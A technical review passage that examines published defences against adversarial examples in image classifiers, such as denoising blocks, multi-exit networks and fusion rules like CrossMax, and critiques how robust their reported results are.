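Xie and colleagues' network with denoising blocks reached 55.7% accuracy on ImageNet under ten steps of PGD with a budget of 16, compared with an earlier best of 27.9%. A ResNet152 that they trained in the same way without the blocks reached 52.5%. The blocks therefore account for 3.2 of the 27.8 points gained, or about 12%. The other 24.6 points come from the adversarial training and from other differences from the earlier system, such as the choice of network.

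| ResNet152, adversarially trained | Clean images | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without denoising blocks | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| With four denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) reported the earlier figure in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They trained a network to give similar logits to an image and its attacked version. Their network with plain adversarial training scored 3.9%. Xie and colleagues got 52.5% from the same basic method a few months later, using 30 PGD steps per training image and 128 GPUs. How well a team carries out adversarial training can evidently matter far more than whether it adds filters.

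The 27.9% was also an unreliable baseline for comparison. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps with the same perturbation budget, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. However, they tested the publicly released networks, and Kannan and colleagues told them that the published results came from different ones.

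Xie and colleagues' blocks helped about as much against a long attack as a short one, raising accuracy by 3.2 points after ten steps and 3.4 points after 2,000, when further steps hardly helped the attacker. However, the blocks also raised accuracy on clean images by 3.0 points, so much of the gain under attack may come from a better classifier overall. Accuracy under the long attack was 65% of clean accuracy with the blocks and 63% without them.

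Extra size probably doesn't explain the gain. When Xie and colleagues trained the networks on clean images only, the blocks changed clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points, close to the variation between repeated runs. Any benefit from the blocks appears only with adversarial training.

### Which parts of the block matter

Xie and colleagues compared non-local means with three filters that use only a small neighbourhood, such as three by three positions. A mean filter averages the values. A median filter takes the middle value in each channel, which discards isolated spikes. A bilateral filter averages the neighbours but gives more weight to similar ones.

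They also built a "null" block with the 1×1 convolution and the residual connection but no filter. It has as many parameters as the mean, median and dot-product versions, so it isolates the effect of the added parameters. Under white-box PGD of up to 100 steps, every filter beat both the null block and four ordinary residual blocks added in the same places. Gaussian non-local means did best, narrowly ahead of the dot-product version.

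The small filters did less well against attackers who had no access to the network. Xie and colleagues used five strong attacks from a 2017 competition, with a perturbation budget of 32, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified all five altered versions correctly.

| Blocks added to an adversarially trained ResNet152 | Accuracy against all five attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
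| Four null blocks | 44.1% |
| Four with mean, median or bilateral filters | 43.6–44.4% |
| Four with non-local means, dot product | 46.2% |
| Four with non-local means, Gaussian | 46.4% |
| Gaussian non-local means after every residual block | 49.5% |

Here the small filters did no better than no filter, and the null block gave about a third of the gain that four non-local blocks gave.

Filtering without the learned convolution was harmful. When Xie and colleagues removed the 1×1 convolution, accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 55.7% to 52.1%, slightly below that of the network with no blocks. Under 100 steps it dropped from 45.5% to 36.8%, lower than the accuracy of the network with no blocks under 2,000 steps. Without the residual connection, the network failed to train.

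These experiments provide little evidence on whether the filters need to sit at several depths. Going from four filtering blocks to 50, one after each of the network's residual blocks, added 3.1 points, but this changed both the number of filters and their positions. Xie and colleagues did not compare four blocks spread through the network with four at a single depth. Their approach won a 2018 competition against 48 unknown attackers, scoring 50.6% to the runner-up's 40.8%. No matching entry without the blocks took part, so we can't tell how much of the margin came from filtering and how much from training.

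### Attacks that may choose any wrong class

Xie and colleagues' white-box attack was adaptive in that it computed gradients through the denoising blocks. But it was easier to resist than an untargeted attack, because it had to make the network predict one randomly chosen class out of ImageNet's thousand. Making a network mistake a terrier for a particular kind of lorry is harder than making it mistake the terrier for whichever other breed of dog is closest.

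Random targets were common on ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues used them on the advice of Athalye and colleagues, who considered them more meaningful for a dataset with so many similar classes. Engstrom and colleagues objected that a defence offers weaker protection if it resists only targeted attacks.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, tested the published ResNet152 networks with an attack that maximised the gap between the highest logit of any wrong class and the logit of the true class. At a budget of 16/255, the network with denoising kept 7.5% accuracy and the one without kept 6.3%. Both had seemed to keep about 40% under a 2,000-step attack that targeted randomly chosen wrong classes.

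Qin and colleagues then trained their own versions of both networks for a budget of 4/255. The denoising network scored 38.9%, and the network with plain adversarial training scored 39.7%. The scores were measured on 1,000 images, so the standard error is about 0.8 points for those near 7% and 1.5 points for those near 39%. Neither comparison shows a clear benefit from the denoising blocks.

The larger budget is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a perturbation too small to see. When Qin and colleagues inspected images attacked at 16/255, they could make out parts of objects from other classes laid over the original picture. At that size, some of the "false" activations in the feature maps may be responses to things visible in the image.

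### Rebuilding the image from several depths

The Feature Pyramid Decoder joins filtering to a form of fusion. Li, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Intrinsic Adversarial Robustness via Feature Pyramid Decoder*, built it to work without adversarial training. It processes each image twice:

1. The network's blocks process the image, with denoising layers inside the early blocks.
2. A restoration module takes the feature maps from every block except the first, enlarges them to a common size, fuses them and converts the result into a new image.
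3. A further denoising layer cleans the new image.
4. The same blocks, with the same weights, process the cleaned image and choose the class.

The decision therefore draws on several depths, but only through a reconstructed image. If the features of an attacked cat image still hold enough detail to reconstruct the cat, the second pass starts from a better image than the first.

Li and colleagues trained the system on images with random noise. At first it learned only to restore the clean image. Once the restoration error fell below a threshold, it also learned to classify, and then trained on its own restored images.

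They put the denoising layers in the early blocks to leave the more abstract features of the later blocks intact. Their evidence for this choice is thin. On MNIST, under 40 steps of white-box PGD with a per-pixel budget of 0.3, a ResNet101 scored 1.67% with filters in its first two blocks and 2.08% with filters in its third and fourth. Early filters scored higher only against attacks transferred from a small separate network, at 31.1% compared with 27.0%.

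The complete system scored 25.6% in the same white-box test, compared with 5.7% for a ResNet101 with Xie and colleagues' blocks. Those blocks were designed for adversarial training, which this comparison appears to have left out. The 25.6% also disappeared when Li and colleagues ran PGD with 100 larger steps at the same budget.

| ResNet101 on MNIST, budget 0.3 | FGSM | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner |
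|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| With the decoder | 31% | 0% | 88% |
| Original, adversarially trained with PGD | 92% | 76% | 90% |
| With the decoder, adversarially trained with PGD | 87% | 64% | 78% |

The second row shows that testing with a single attack can be misleading. PGD found an adversarial example for essentially every image, so the 88% in the last column only means that the Carlini-Wagner attack failed to find them. With adversarial training, the decoder made the network less accurate under all three attacks. Li and colleagues stress that attacks on the decoder took longer to run, but that doesn't make the network robust if the attacks still succeed.

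The results on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, look much better. Under a 40-step PGD attack with perturbations of up to 8/256, adding the decoder to adversarially trained networks raised scores from 36% to 47% on ResNet101, from 26% to 35% on ResNet50, and from 36% to 78% on ResNeXt50, a related design.

Another of Li and colleagues' tests shows that the 78% is too high, though. When they computed PGD examples on an undefended ResNeXt50 and transferred them to the defended one, its accuracy was 62%. A transferred attack that lowers accuracy more than a white-box one points to gradient masking. Li and colleagues also noticed that some attacks on their networks "effectively fail" and return many images unchanged.

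Part of the cause may be the tanh function placed just before the softmax to limit how much the output can vary. Tanh squeezes each score to between −1 and 1 and is almost flat for large inputs, so very little gradient may pass through it. Because tanh never changes which score is largest, an attacker could compute gradients from the scores before it and still attack the same predictions.

Li and colleagues report no attack of this kind. They used standard attacks from a public toolbox, computed gradients through the whole system, and designed no attack specifically for the decoder. They released their trained network so that others could test it.

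### Multiplying features by their filtered copy

Ma and Lian (2022), in *An Effective Fusion Method to Enhance the Robustness of CNN*, asked how best to connect a filter to a network. By "fusion" they mean that connection, so their method does not combine predictions or features from several depths at the end. Where Xie and colleagues add the filtered features to the originals, Ma and Lian multiply the two:

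$$F' = D(F) \odot F, \qquad F'' = D(R_1(F')) \odot R_1(F').$$

$F$ is the feature map, $D$ is a mean or median filter and $R_1$ is the first residual stage of a ResNet18. Ma and Lian call $\odot$ a dot product, but it is presumably element-by-element multiplication, because the result has to keep the shape of a feature map.

Multiplying features by their filtered copy suppresses isolated spikes much more strongly than adding the copy does, but it has no such advantage against false activations that cover a whole region. Suppose a three-by-three mean filter is applied to a false activation of size $a$ surrounded by zeros. The filter returns $a/9$ at that position, and the product is $a^2/9$. Inside a large patch where every value is $a$, the filter returns $a$ and the product is $a^2$, nine times as much. If the network added the filtered copy instead, the two results would be $1.11a$ and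 $2a$, a ratio of only 1.8.

Ma and Lian put filters before the first and second stages of ResNet18. They also tried the filters in CIFS, a network that learns to suppress channels unrelated to the class. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent for networks they trained with the mean filter on 20-step PGD examples.

| Network | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
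| ResNet18, filter inserted directly | 53.36 | 50.86 | 49.29 |
| ResNet18, filter multiplied | 53.59 | 51.37 | 49.64 |
| CIFS, no filter | 54.53 | 51.61 | 51.24 |
| CIFS, filter inserted directly | 54.72 | 51.62 | 50.85 |
| CIFS, filter multiplied | 55.14 | 52.40 | 51.81 |

Multiplication scores higher in every column, but mostly by less than one point. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each score has a standard error of about half a point, not counting variation between training runs, and Ma and Lian report no repeated runs. When they trained with ten-step PGD, CIFS with the multiplied filter scored slightly lower than CIFS without a filter under the 10-step and 20-step attacks, and 0.7 points higher under the 100-step attack.

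The ResNet18 results don't include an adversarially trained ResNet18 without the filter, so they compare two ways of attaching the filter but don't show whether it helps. Against FGSM, multiplication did better than direct insertion at a perturbation budget of 12/255 but worse at 8/255 and 20/255.

Ma and Lian used ordinary FGSM and PGD and describe no adaptive attack. They did not use AutoAttack, although it had been available for two years. They don't report the budget for their PGD tests, so their scores are hard to compare with other CIFAR-10 results.

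### Damping neurons in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each one into a vector called a token. An extra class token gathers information from the patches, and the head uses it to classify the image after the last layer. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) found that attacks changed the class token very little in the first three of twelve layers and a great deal in the last three. They concluded that a defence should act early, before the perturbation grows.

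Their defence, NeuroShield-ViT, looks for the neurons that matter only when an image is under attack. It needs a calibration set of clean images paired with attacked versions. For neuron $j$ in layer $l$, it multiplies the activation $a$ by the gradient $g$ and sums over the patches:

$$I_j^l = \sum_i a_{i,j}^l\, g_{i,j}^l.$$

The sum is a rough estimate of the neuron's influence on the output. The method lists the most influential neurons for clean images and for attacked ones, then keeps those that appear only on the attacked list. In the main experiments, it multiplied these neurons' activations by 0.1 for every later image, clean or attacked. The rest of the network stayed the same and needed no retraining.

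Islam and colleagues tested the defence on 200 images per dataset, using FGSM, PGD and an attack that changes an image until its final class token resembles that of an image from another class. On a hundred ImageNet classes, it raised the accuracy of ViT-B, a standard model of this type, from 0% to 71.6% against the token-matching attack and from 11.7% to 71.3% against 100-step PGD. Accuracy on clean images fell from 88.0% to 85.7%.

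Those gains are very large for such a simple change, and how the scores change with the number of PGD steps suggests a reason. When the attack on DeiT-B, another vision transformer, went from 20 to 100 steps, the undefended network's accuracy fell from 24.1% to 10.0%, while the defended network's rose from 44.2% to 52.3%. In six of the eight combinations of network and dataset, the defended network scored higher against the longer attack than against the shorter one.

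Running an attack for more steps on the defended network should not raise that network's accuracy. The pattern makes sense if Islam and colleagues computed the adversarial examples on the original network and then tested the defended one on them, since extra steps can fit an example so closely to one network that it transfers less well to another. They describe no attack computed on the network after damping, so these results are not evidence of robustness to an adaptive attacker.

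Such an attack would be easy to run. Multiplying a fixed set of activations by 0.1 has the same effect as shrinking the weights applied to them, so the defended network is a vision transformer with slightly different weights, and gradients pass through it normally. Islam and colleagues mention gradient masking as a possible reason for the small gains against FGSM, and they warn that a list of neurons chosen in advance may not suit new kinds of attack.

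The comparison between NeuroShield-ViT and adversarial training is not reassuring either. NeuroShield-ViT scored 70.3% against 100-step PGD and the adversarially trained network scored 27.5%, but that network was trained on only the 200 calibration pairs, over 20 passes. Xie and colleagues used all of ImageNet, about 1.28 million images, for adversarial training.

The experiment most relevant to filter placement varied which layers the method damped. Damping only the later layers left accuracy near zero until the range extended back to about the fourth layer. Damping the first layer alone gave high accuracy, and damping more layers barely changed it, so cleaning features at a single early depth was enough against these attacks.

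## The view that an attacker can reach every depth

Sceptics of fusion can accept that an attack on the last layer leaves usable evidence in earlier blocks. But they expect that an attacker who knows the classifier relies on this evidence will destroy it too.

### Retraining part of a network

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether replacing a network's last layers removes the weakness, as it should if those layers are the source. They used VGG and ResNet networks, which they split into six modules at the points where the feature maps shrink. They first trained a whole network, either on ordinary images or with adversarial training. Then they chose a cut-off point, reset the weights on one side of it, and retrained that side with the other kind of training while keeping the rest of the network frozen.

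Adversarial training used seven steps of PGD at 8/255, and testing used 200 steps. In two VGGs and two ResNets on CIFAR-10, adversarially retraining the early modules made the network much more robust, even though the frozen later modules had never been trained on adversarial examples, while retraining only the late modules did not. Conversely, ordinary retraining of just the first two modules of an adversarially trained network removed its robustness but hardly changed its accuracy on clean images.

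Siddiqui and Breuel also tried every combination of modules in a ResNet18 and found that no mixture of early and late ones worked better than a single cut-off. Median robust accuracy dropped whenever the initial modules received ordinary training. When they moved the cut-off one layer at a time, the first layer brought the largest gain, and the benefit levelled off after about seven layers.

The pattern is weaker on ImageNet, which has larger images. Siddiqui and Breuel tested only a ResNet50 there, using a one-step form of adversarial training that takes less compute, at 4/255. The middle modules mattered as well. They conclude that retraining only the early layers is "both necessary and sufficient" for robustness, which fits their CIFAR-10 results better than their ImageNet results.

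### Whether the probes and the retraining disagree

In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ResNet152, probe accuracy collapsed only in the last layers, but this does not rule out a weakness in the early layers. A probe measures what class information survives an attack aimed at the output, whereas retraining tests which weights have to change before the network can resist an attack aimed at its current version. Both results can be true of the same network if its early layers respond to faint patterns that an attacker can exploit and its later layers amplify that response.

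Siddiqui and Breuel's plots of the features fit this account. They sampled the vectors of channel values at 100 positions in each of 1,000 images and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar vectors close together. In a normally trained ResNet50, the distributions for clean and attacked images already differed visibly after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. In an adversarially trained network, they matched closely. However, the shifted features may still contain class information, since probes can be accurate even on badly disturbed features.

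The retraining experiment is nevertheless bad news for some kinds of fusion. Suppose a fused classifier uses the depths in $S$, and the earliest of them is $k$. The network computes all its later features from $h_k$, so the fused scores depend on the image only through $h_k$:

$$F_S(x) = G(h_k(x)), \qquad k = \min S,$$

for some function $G$. Siddiqui and Breuel froze the blocks up to a cut-off and adversarially retrained everything after it. In effect, they were searching for a robust $G$, with several nonlinear blocks at their disposal where a probe has a single linear layer. The search gave poor robustness when the frozen part included the first two modules.

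A fused head on top of a normally trained network has the same problem, because it uses early features that an attacker can already manipulate. The failed search doesn't prove that no robust $G$ exists, since training may miss it and the retrained blocks can't represent every function. It also isn't evidence against fusion in a network whose early blocks were adversarially trained too.

### Turning intermediate features into an attack

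*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reports that adversarially trained networks resist perturbations at the input but remain highly vulnerable at their latent (intermediate) layers. But the attack proposed in the same study was only comparable to PGD, so exploiting this weakness gave an attacker little advantage over PGD at the time.

In *Piercing Through Adversarial Defenses with Latent Features*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) first ran PGD against a head they had trained on a single intermediate layer. In a normally trained WideResNet, a residual network with extra channels, ten steps of this attack on the 17th convolutional layer disrupted features throughout the network and made the final output wrong. They then ran 100 steps against individual residual blocks in seven published defences. Attacks on early blocks often carried over to the final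 output, and defences that had looked strong against ordinary PGD lost much of their accuracy.

By contrast, when Fort and Lakshminarayanan fooled the probe at layer 10, the later probes still gave the right answer. The design of the heads may explain part of the difference, though neither team tested this. Yu and colleagues' heads average each channel over all positions before a linear layer, while Fort and Lakshminarayanan's probes use every feature separately. With 256 channels on a 32 by 32 grid, for example, a full probe has 262,144 inputs and a pooled head has 256. An attacker can fool the full probe with tiny changes to many features, and later blocks may ignore those changes. To fool the pooled head, the attacker has to shift channel averages, which later blocks are more likely to react to.

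Gradient masking is another possible explanation, because a head attached to an earlier layer may give PGD better directions than the output does. Yu and colleagues suggest that intermediate features may be sensitive to the image even when the loss at the output is flat. If so, their seven results reflect weak testing of those defences at least as much as how errors spread between depths.

Their full attack, LAFEAT, combines depths. The attacker freezes the target network, trains a head on each intermediate block using the training images, and adds up the logits with weights $\lambda_l$:

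$$Z_\lambda(x') = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \lambda_l\, g_l(h_l(x')), \qquad \lambda_l \ge 0, \quad \sum_{l=1}^{L} \lambda_l = 1.$$

PGD then searches within the budget for an image that maximises a loss on $Z_\lambda$, and the attacker tries that image on the original network. With equal weights, $Z_\lambda$ is the averaged prediction $F_S$ of a self-ensemble. LAFEAT therefore builds a fused classifier to break an unfused one. If the target classifier already averages its depths, the attacker doesn't have to train the heads, because the defender has already trained them.

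Searching over all the weights would take too long, so Yu and colleagues paired the output with one intermediate block at a time, starting with equal weights, and kept the pair that worked best. In most of the defended networks, the best block to pair with the output was the penultimate residual block. In one exception, a defence that pulls the features of each class towards a common prototype, the sixth block from the end was weakest. Because the best block was usually so close to the output, the full attack is weaker evidence about early depths than the attacks on single blocks.

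Yu and colleagues report that LAFEAT was stronger and faster than the best attacks of early 2021 on a wide range of defences. It matched the top entry on a public leaderboard of attacks against TRADES, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. These results can't be attributed to the intermediate features alone, because LAFEAT also uses momentum, a shrinking step size, a modified loss and separate runs aimed at different wrong classes. The scores also don't measure whether the other heads were wrong, because an attack counts as a success when the original output is wrong.

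### Three attacks on a network with several exits

Some networks have classifiers at several depths so that an easy image can leave through an early exit, which saves the computation of running the remaining blocks. In *Triple Wins*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied how to attack and defend such networks. In their design, an image leaves at the first exit whose prediction is confident enough, as measured by its entropy. The network uses only that exit's prediction and doesn't combine predictions from several depths by averaging or voting.

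Write $\ell_j(x') = J(g_j(h_j(x')), y)$ for the loss at exit $j$ and $N$ for the number of exits. Hu and colleagues define three attacks.

- The single attack targets one exit: $x_i = \arg\max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}(x)} \ell_i(x')$.
- The average attack targets all of them together: $x_{\text{avg}} = \arg\max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}(x)} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell_j(x')$.
- The max-average attack runs the single attack on every exit and keeps the result that does most damage overall: $x_{\max} = x_{i^*}$, where $i^* = \arg\max_i \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell_j(x_i)$.

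The average attack is the joint attack that Fort and Lakshminarayanan's layer-transfer experiments did not include. With a perfect search, it would reach an average loss at least as high as that of the max-average attack, which chooses among only $N$ candidates.

Hu and colleagues added six early exits to a ResNet38, two in each of its three groups of residual blocks. The table gives the whole system's accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

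| Target of the attack | Ordinary training | Trained on attacks against the last exit | Trained on max-average attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 92.43 | 83.74 | 83.79 |
| First exit | 0.12 | 12.02 | 69.71 |
| Second exit | 0.01 | 5.58 | 63.11 |
| Third exit | 0.04 | 42.73 | 60.72 |
| Last exit | 0.13 | 42.74 | 49.82 |
| All exits, average attack | 0.01 | 9.14 | 43.32 |
| All exits, max-average attack | 0.01 | 7.15 | 43.43 |

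After ordinary training, every attack succeeded on almost every image, including the one that targeted only the last exit. The exit rule makes this weaker evidence that errors spread, because it discards an early exit's right answer when the confidence is too low. The image then moves on, and a confident wrong answer at the last exit becomes the network's output. A rule that averaged the exits would have counted the low-confidence right answers.

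The middle column gives some support to the claim that damage stays local. Hu and colleagues trained all the exits on these examples, which targeted the last exit, but this did little to protect the first two. A direct attack on the second exit still cut accuracy to 5.58%, while the third exit, in the next group of blocks, was about as well protected as the last. Attacks on the last exit evidently exploit different weaknesses from attacks on the first two.

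This kind of independence hurt the defender, though, because an attacker can choose whichever exit is weakest. The average attack reduced accuracy to 9.14%, and the attacker didn't need to know in advance which exit that was.

Training on max-average attacks closed the gap. A ResNet38 with extra exits trained this way scored at least 43.32%, compared with 42.29% for an adversarially trained ResNet38 without them. A MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, scored 46.99% with exits and 46.92% without, and a small MNIST network scored 96.43% with exits and 96.31% without. Each CIFAR-10 score has a standard error of about half a point, so even the ResNet38 gain is barely distinguishable from noise. The exits improved speed more clearly, reducing computation by 27% to 34% across the three networks.

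The robust accuracy is probably somewhat too high as well. Hu and colleagues take the lowest overall accuracy under any single attack, whereas AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any one of its attacks succeeds. An image that is classified correctly under the average attack may be misclassified under an attack on the sixth exit. None of the attacks Hu and colleagues use accounts for the confidence thresholds, although an adaptive attacker would try to make an image exit early with a wrong answer.

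### How far an attack on one exit spreads

*Triple Wins* gives the accuracy of the whole system, which doesn't show how many exits a single attack fools. *NEO-KD* (2023) measures this directly, and claims that an attack on one exit degrades all the others because they share parameters. It tested a seven-exit MSDNet, a network with dense connections between layers, after adversarial training on CIFAR-100. The experiment used only images that all seven exits classified correctly, and attacked each exit in turn with 50 steps of PGD aimed at that exit alone. The table shows the percentage of the resulting images that fooled each exit.

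| Exit under attack | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit 4 | Exit 5 | Exit 6 | Exit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.6 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 15.0 | 12.6 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 32.4 | 73.3 | 30.4 | 24.6 | 23.4 |
| 7 | 16.4 | 15.0 | 15.9 | 17.6 | 21.0 | 35.6 | 80.0 |

The attack does reach every exit, as the sceptics say, but across all seven attacks it fooled the exits it didn't target only 23.7% of the time on average, and the rate generally fell with distance. Adding up each row shows that an attack on one exit fools between 1.9 and 2.4 exits on average, well short of the four that make a majority. Fusion by voting would therefore correct many of these errors. The damage stays mostly local in this network too, although it is less sharply confined than in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ResNet152.

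An attacker who knows about all the exits can do much more damage by attacking them together than with the best attack on any one exit. On CIFAR-100, the max-average attack left the individual exits with 24.8% to 28.3% accuracy. The average attack, which optimises a single perturbation within the usual budget against all seven exits, left them with 16.8% to 19.4%. The average attack ran for 100 steps and the max-average attack for 50, but in the same study's tests of its own defence the extra steps made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10, with three exits, the max-average attack left 44.8% to 46.9% accuracy and the average attack left 38.0% to 41.4%.

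These are adversarially trained networks with jointly trained exits, so the result doesn't establish what would happen to probes on an undefended ResNet152. But it does show that a joint attack can do heavy damage at every exit even when an attack on a single exit does mostly local damage.

In a separate test, *NEO-KD* tries a form of fusion, combining the prediction of the exit where an image leaves with those of all earlier exits. Under the average attack on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network reached at most 41.21% accuracy this way, compared with 41.42% at its best single exit. Combining the exits did not improve on the best single exit, even though the attack maximised the average loss of the separate exits and did not target the combined prediction.

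### Training the exits to fail differently

*NEO-KD* proposes a defence that adds two goals to adversarial training. Each exit learns to match its prediction for an attacked image to the average prediction that it and its immediate neighbours give for the clean version. It also learns from a second set of labels that keeps the true class and a few wrong ones, which differ between exits. On CIFAR-100 with seven exits, each gets 14 of the 99 wrong classes. The idea is that exits whose second most likely classes differ will be harder to push into the same mistake.

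The table compares average accuracy (%) over all exits under the average attack. The attack budget was 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for the CIFAR sets, and 2/255 for ImageNet and its reduced version, Tiny-ImageNet.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | With both extra goals |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.75 | 93.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40.04 | 44.20 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 steps) | 18.05 | 22.82 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 27.61 | 30.56 |
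| ImageNet | 25.58 | 29.98 |

Outside MNIST the gains are three to five points, which is large enough to matter, but it is less clear whether they come from keeping errors apart. On CIFAR-10, matching the neighbours alone raised the average to 40.97%. Using only the separate labels, which were supposed to stop attacks from spreading, lowered it to 39.01%. The two together raised it to 44.20%.

Attacks did spread less between exits on CIFAR-100, fooling the untargeted exits 20.1% of the time, down from 23.7%. But their average success rate at the targeted exit also fell, from 77.2% to 60.8%. Relative to that rate, spread rose slightly, from 31% to 33%. The training seems to have made each exit harder to fool without making the exits more independent.

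The tests with stronger attacks are hard to interpret. AutoAttack should be more demanding than PGD, yet the network without the extra goals averaged 37.98% against AutoAttack and 18.05% against 100-step PGD. This may be because AutoAttack stopped once it changed one combined prediction, without disturbing the remaining exits. For the network with the extra goals, the scores against Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack are identical to two decimal places at all seven exits, which suggests a copying error.

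### Combining defences that are weak alone

Fusion relies on the idea that several unreliable judgements can together produce a reliable one. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this idea on three combinations of whole defences. For each dataset, they sampled 100 test images, kept those that the network classified correctly, and searched for the smallest perturbation that would defeat the entire combination. They defeated all three combinations on every image they kept.

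The first combination, called feature squeezing, compares the network's predictions for an image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. If the predictions differ too much, it flags the image as adversarial. The second takes a vote among a general classifier and many specialists, each of which covers only some of the classes. The third runs three separately designed detectors and rejects an image if any of them flags it as adversarial. The table gives the average $L_2$ size of the perturbations that He and colleagues needed.

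| Combination | Data | No defence | Strongest part alone | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| General classifier and specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | not given | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

To fool each combination, the attacker had to change the image between 60% and about 240% more than to fool an undefended network. He et al. still call the defences weak, because the changes remained small and the combinations were only slightly stronger than their best component. On CIFAR-10, even an L2 change of 0.601 is only about a third of the change FGSM makes at 8/255.

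The distances are upper limits on the perturbation an attacker needs, since a better search might find a smaller one. The CIFAR-10 row for feature squeezing shows how loose these limits can be. An image that evades the combination has to get similar predictions from all three copies, so it will usually fool the reduced-colour copy too. It should therefore need a perturbation at least roughly as large as one that fools that copy alone, yet the measured distance was smaller. The search against colour reduction, which blocks gradients, had probably missed smaller perturbations. The 81% increase for the specialists may also be too high, because He and colleagues required a particular wrong class and a unanimous vote, while the figure of 1.38 appears to come from attacks that could produce any wrong class.

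Of these, the three detectors are the closest to fusion across depths. One examines the image, another the network's inner convolutional layers, and the third its final hidden layer. He and colleagues built adversarial examples against one detector at a time and tested them on the others. Examples made to evade the inner-layer detector also evaded the final-layer one 92% of the time, compared with only 18% in the other direction.

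That asymmetry would make sense if disturbances inside a network carry forward to its last layer, while an attack on the last layer can leave earlier layers looking normal. It could also mean that the final-layer detector was the easiest to fool, since examples made against the image detector evaded the final-layer detector 96% of the time. Either way, a second detector at another depth caught most of the images that targeted only the last layer. It was much less useful against an attacker who targeted all three detectors and needed an average perturbation of only 0.18 to do so.

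## When combining depths forces a larger perturbation

He and colleagues defeated every combination of defences they attacked, but they had to change the images more than they did for an undefended network. Fusion across depths is worthwhile if it also increases the required change by an amount that is large compared with the attacker's budget. Simple geometry shows when to expect such an increase.

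### Concatenation as a sum of heads

Suppose a classifier joins the features from $K$ depths and applies one linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$. The columns of $W$ divide into slices $W_1, \dots, W_K$, one for each depth, so

$$W \begin{bmatrix} h_1 \\ \vdots \\ h_K \end{bmatrix} + b = \sum_{l=1}^{K} W_l h_l + b.$$

Each term $W_l h_l$ is a set of class scores from a linear head at one depth, so a linear classifier on concatenated features is a self-ensemble that adds its heads' scores. It differs from a self-ensemble with separately trained heads only in training. Separate heads each learn to predict the class, but concatenation fits all the heads together, so one can learn to correct another and need not classify well alone.

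The sum does not limit how much one depth can contribute, so if an attack causes a large enough error at the final depth, it outweighs correct evidence from all the others. A classifier with more nonlinear layers after the concatenation could in principle learn to ignore a depth that disagrees with the rest. But it may not learn this from clean images, because the depths seldom disagree so strongly without an attack.

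### One overconfident head

For example, three heads might score a photograph of a dog on only two classes, dog and car. After an attack on the last layer, the early head's scores are (2, 0), the middle head's are (3, 0) and the final head's are (0, 9), so the predicted class depends on the fusion rule.

| Rule | Dog | Car | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of logits | 5 | 9 | car |
| Mean of logits | 1.67 | 3 | car |
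| Mean of probabilities | 0.61 | 0.39 | dog |
| Median of logits | 2 | 0 | dog |
| Majority vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | dog |

Taking the sum or the mean gives car as soon as the final head scores car more than 5 points above dog, however confidently the other two heads predict dog. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reject averaged logits because this lets an attacker focus entirely on one head.

Averaging probabilities limits the influence of one wrong head, because no head can add more than 1 to a class's total. But a wrong head with high confidence can still outweigh two correct heads with low confidence. If the early and middle heads favored dog by only 0.2 and 0.3 points, the mean probability of dog would be 0.37 and the prediction would be car.

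The median does not depend on the size of the final head's error, so the attacker has to change a second head. Changing the early head from (2, 0) to (0, 1) is enough. The median scores become 0 for dog and 1 for car, and car wins the vote two to one.

Once that second head also favours the wrong class, the final head's error no longer has to be large. Suppose the early and final heads both give (0, 1) and the middle head still gives (3, 0). The sum favours dog by 3 to 2, but the median and the vote choose car. The mean can therefore fail because of one large error, and the median because of two small ones. Which is harder to produce depends on the network.

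### CrossMax step by step

CrossMax, Fort and Lakshminarayanan's rule for combining probes, adds two subtractions before the median. Its inspiration is the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. With $z_{l,c}$ for the logit that head $l$ gives class $c$, the rule computes

$$a_{l,c} = z_{l,c} - \max_{j} z_{l,j}, \qquad b_{l,c} = a_{l,c} - \max_{k} a_{k,c}, \qquad F_c = \operatorname{median}_l\; b_{l,c}.$$

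The per-head subtraction sets each head's highest score to 0 and makes its other scores negative. In the dog example, the heads become (0, −2), (0, −3) and (−9, 0). The per-class subtraction then raises each class's scores, where necessary, so that the highest across heads is 0. Both classes already have a highest score of 0, so nothing changes. The medians are 0 for dog and −2 for car, and CrossMax predicts dog. If the attacker changes the early head's scores to (0, 1), the medians become −1 and 0, and CrossMax predicts car.

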